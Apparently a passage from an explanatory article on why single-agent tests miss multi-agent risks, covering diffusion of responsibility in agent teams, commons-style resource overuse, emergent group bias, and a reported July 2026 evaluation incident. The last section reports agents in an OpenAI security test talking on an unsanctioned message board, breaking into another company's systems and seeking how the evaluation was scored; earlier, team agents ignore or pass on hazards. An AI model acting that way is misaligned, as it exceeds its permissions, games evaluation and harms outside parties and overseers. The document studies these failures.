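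Researchers can now often predict the kind of behaviour that follows such training. They still have to measure how often it occurs, and the gap between 20 and 6 per cent shows how much the rate depends on the questions they ask. No one can predict which harmless question will get a sinister answer until they run the model.

### Teams that check less

Many companies now have several AI agents work together on one task. Testing each agent alone is not enough to predict whether the team will be safe, because the team's safety also depends on how the agents' work is combined. Suppose that each of five agents notices and reports a hazard 90 per cent of the time when working alone, and that their failures are independent. If any one of them can raise the alarm, they all miss the hazard only once in 100,000 tasks. But if each agent has its own part of the work and every part must be safe, the team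 succeeds only 59 per cent of the time.

Both calculations also assume that agents behave the same way in a team as they do alone. But in *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) found that teams could act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored problems or passed them on. In the first calculation, each agent's rate of raising the alarm would have to fall from 90 to below 37 per cent before the team of five did worse than one agent alone.

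Human psychology offered a reason to expect this. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of the students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before it ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five people each independently have a 31 per cent chance of helping, the chance that at least one does is 84 per cent, so the victim is no better off with five listeners than with one. Someone who expected language models to copy human habits could have predicted the kind of failure, but not how often it would happen.

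The remedies were harder to predict. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinating agent publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. These remedies concern how agents divide the work, so testing a single agent could not have compared them.

### Good agents, bad outcomes

A group can also do badly when each agent behaves as it would alone. *Worse Together* (Paliskara and colleagues, November 2026) simulated four settings in which people share resources. The group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

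A textbook model shows how this can happen. Suppose that users take a total amount X of some resource, and that each unit is worth 1 − X because heavy use degrades it. One agent that serves everybody takes X = ½, which gives the highest possible total value, ¼. If n agents each do the best they can for their own user, given what the others take, each takes 1/(n + 1) and the total value is

n / (n + 1)²

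With four agents this is 0.16, 36 per cent less than the best result. With ten it is about 0.083, a third of the best. No agent has made a mistake or disobeyed its user, so testing whether each one serves its user well would reveal no fault.

Economists have studied this problem for decades, so the direction of Paliskara's result was predictable from the incentives. It is harder to predict how much worse a group of real language models will do, because they may cooperate more or less than economists assume in the textbook analysis.

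Sometimes even the direction of a group's bias is hard to predict from one agent. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, 2025) describes experiments in which language models repeatedly met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own last few rounds, yet the whole population soon agreed on one name. Populations strongly favoured some names even where an agent with no history showed no preference, so an agent's first choices did not predict the group's. Testing single agents with many different histories would be more informative, because the bias comes from how they react to earlier successes and failures.

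### A message board nobody planned

The most serious case so far happened by accident in July 2026, when agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation at OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

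Tests of one agent might have shown that it would look for information about scoring or use a channel it was not supposed to have, but not that hundreds of agents would join in, because an agent tested alone has no others to communicate with. The number of agents also matters. If only one agent in a thousand would start such a board, a hundred separate tests would miss this behaviour 90 per cent of the time, but among 1,200 agents the chance that at least one does it is about 70 per cent. Once the board exists, the other agents only have to find and read it, which may be far more common than starting one.

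People who knew of such tendencies could have predicted roughly what kind of behaviour would occur, but METR's figures come from a single incident and can't show how often it would happen again. Testing small groups would not have helped much either, because at the same one-in-a-thousand rate, only about 1 per cent of ten-agent trials would include an agent that starts a board.
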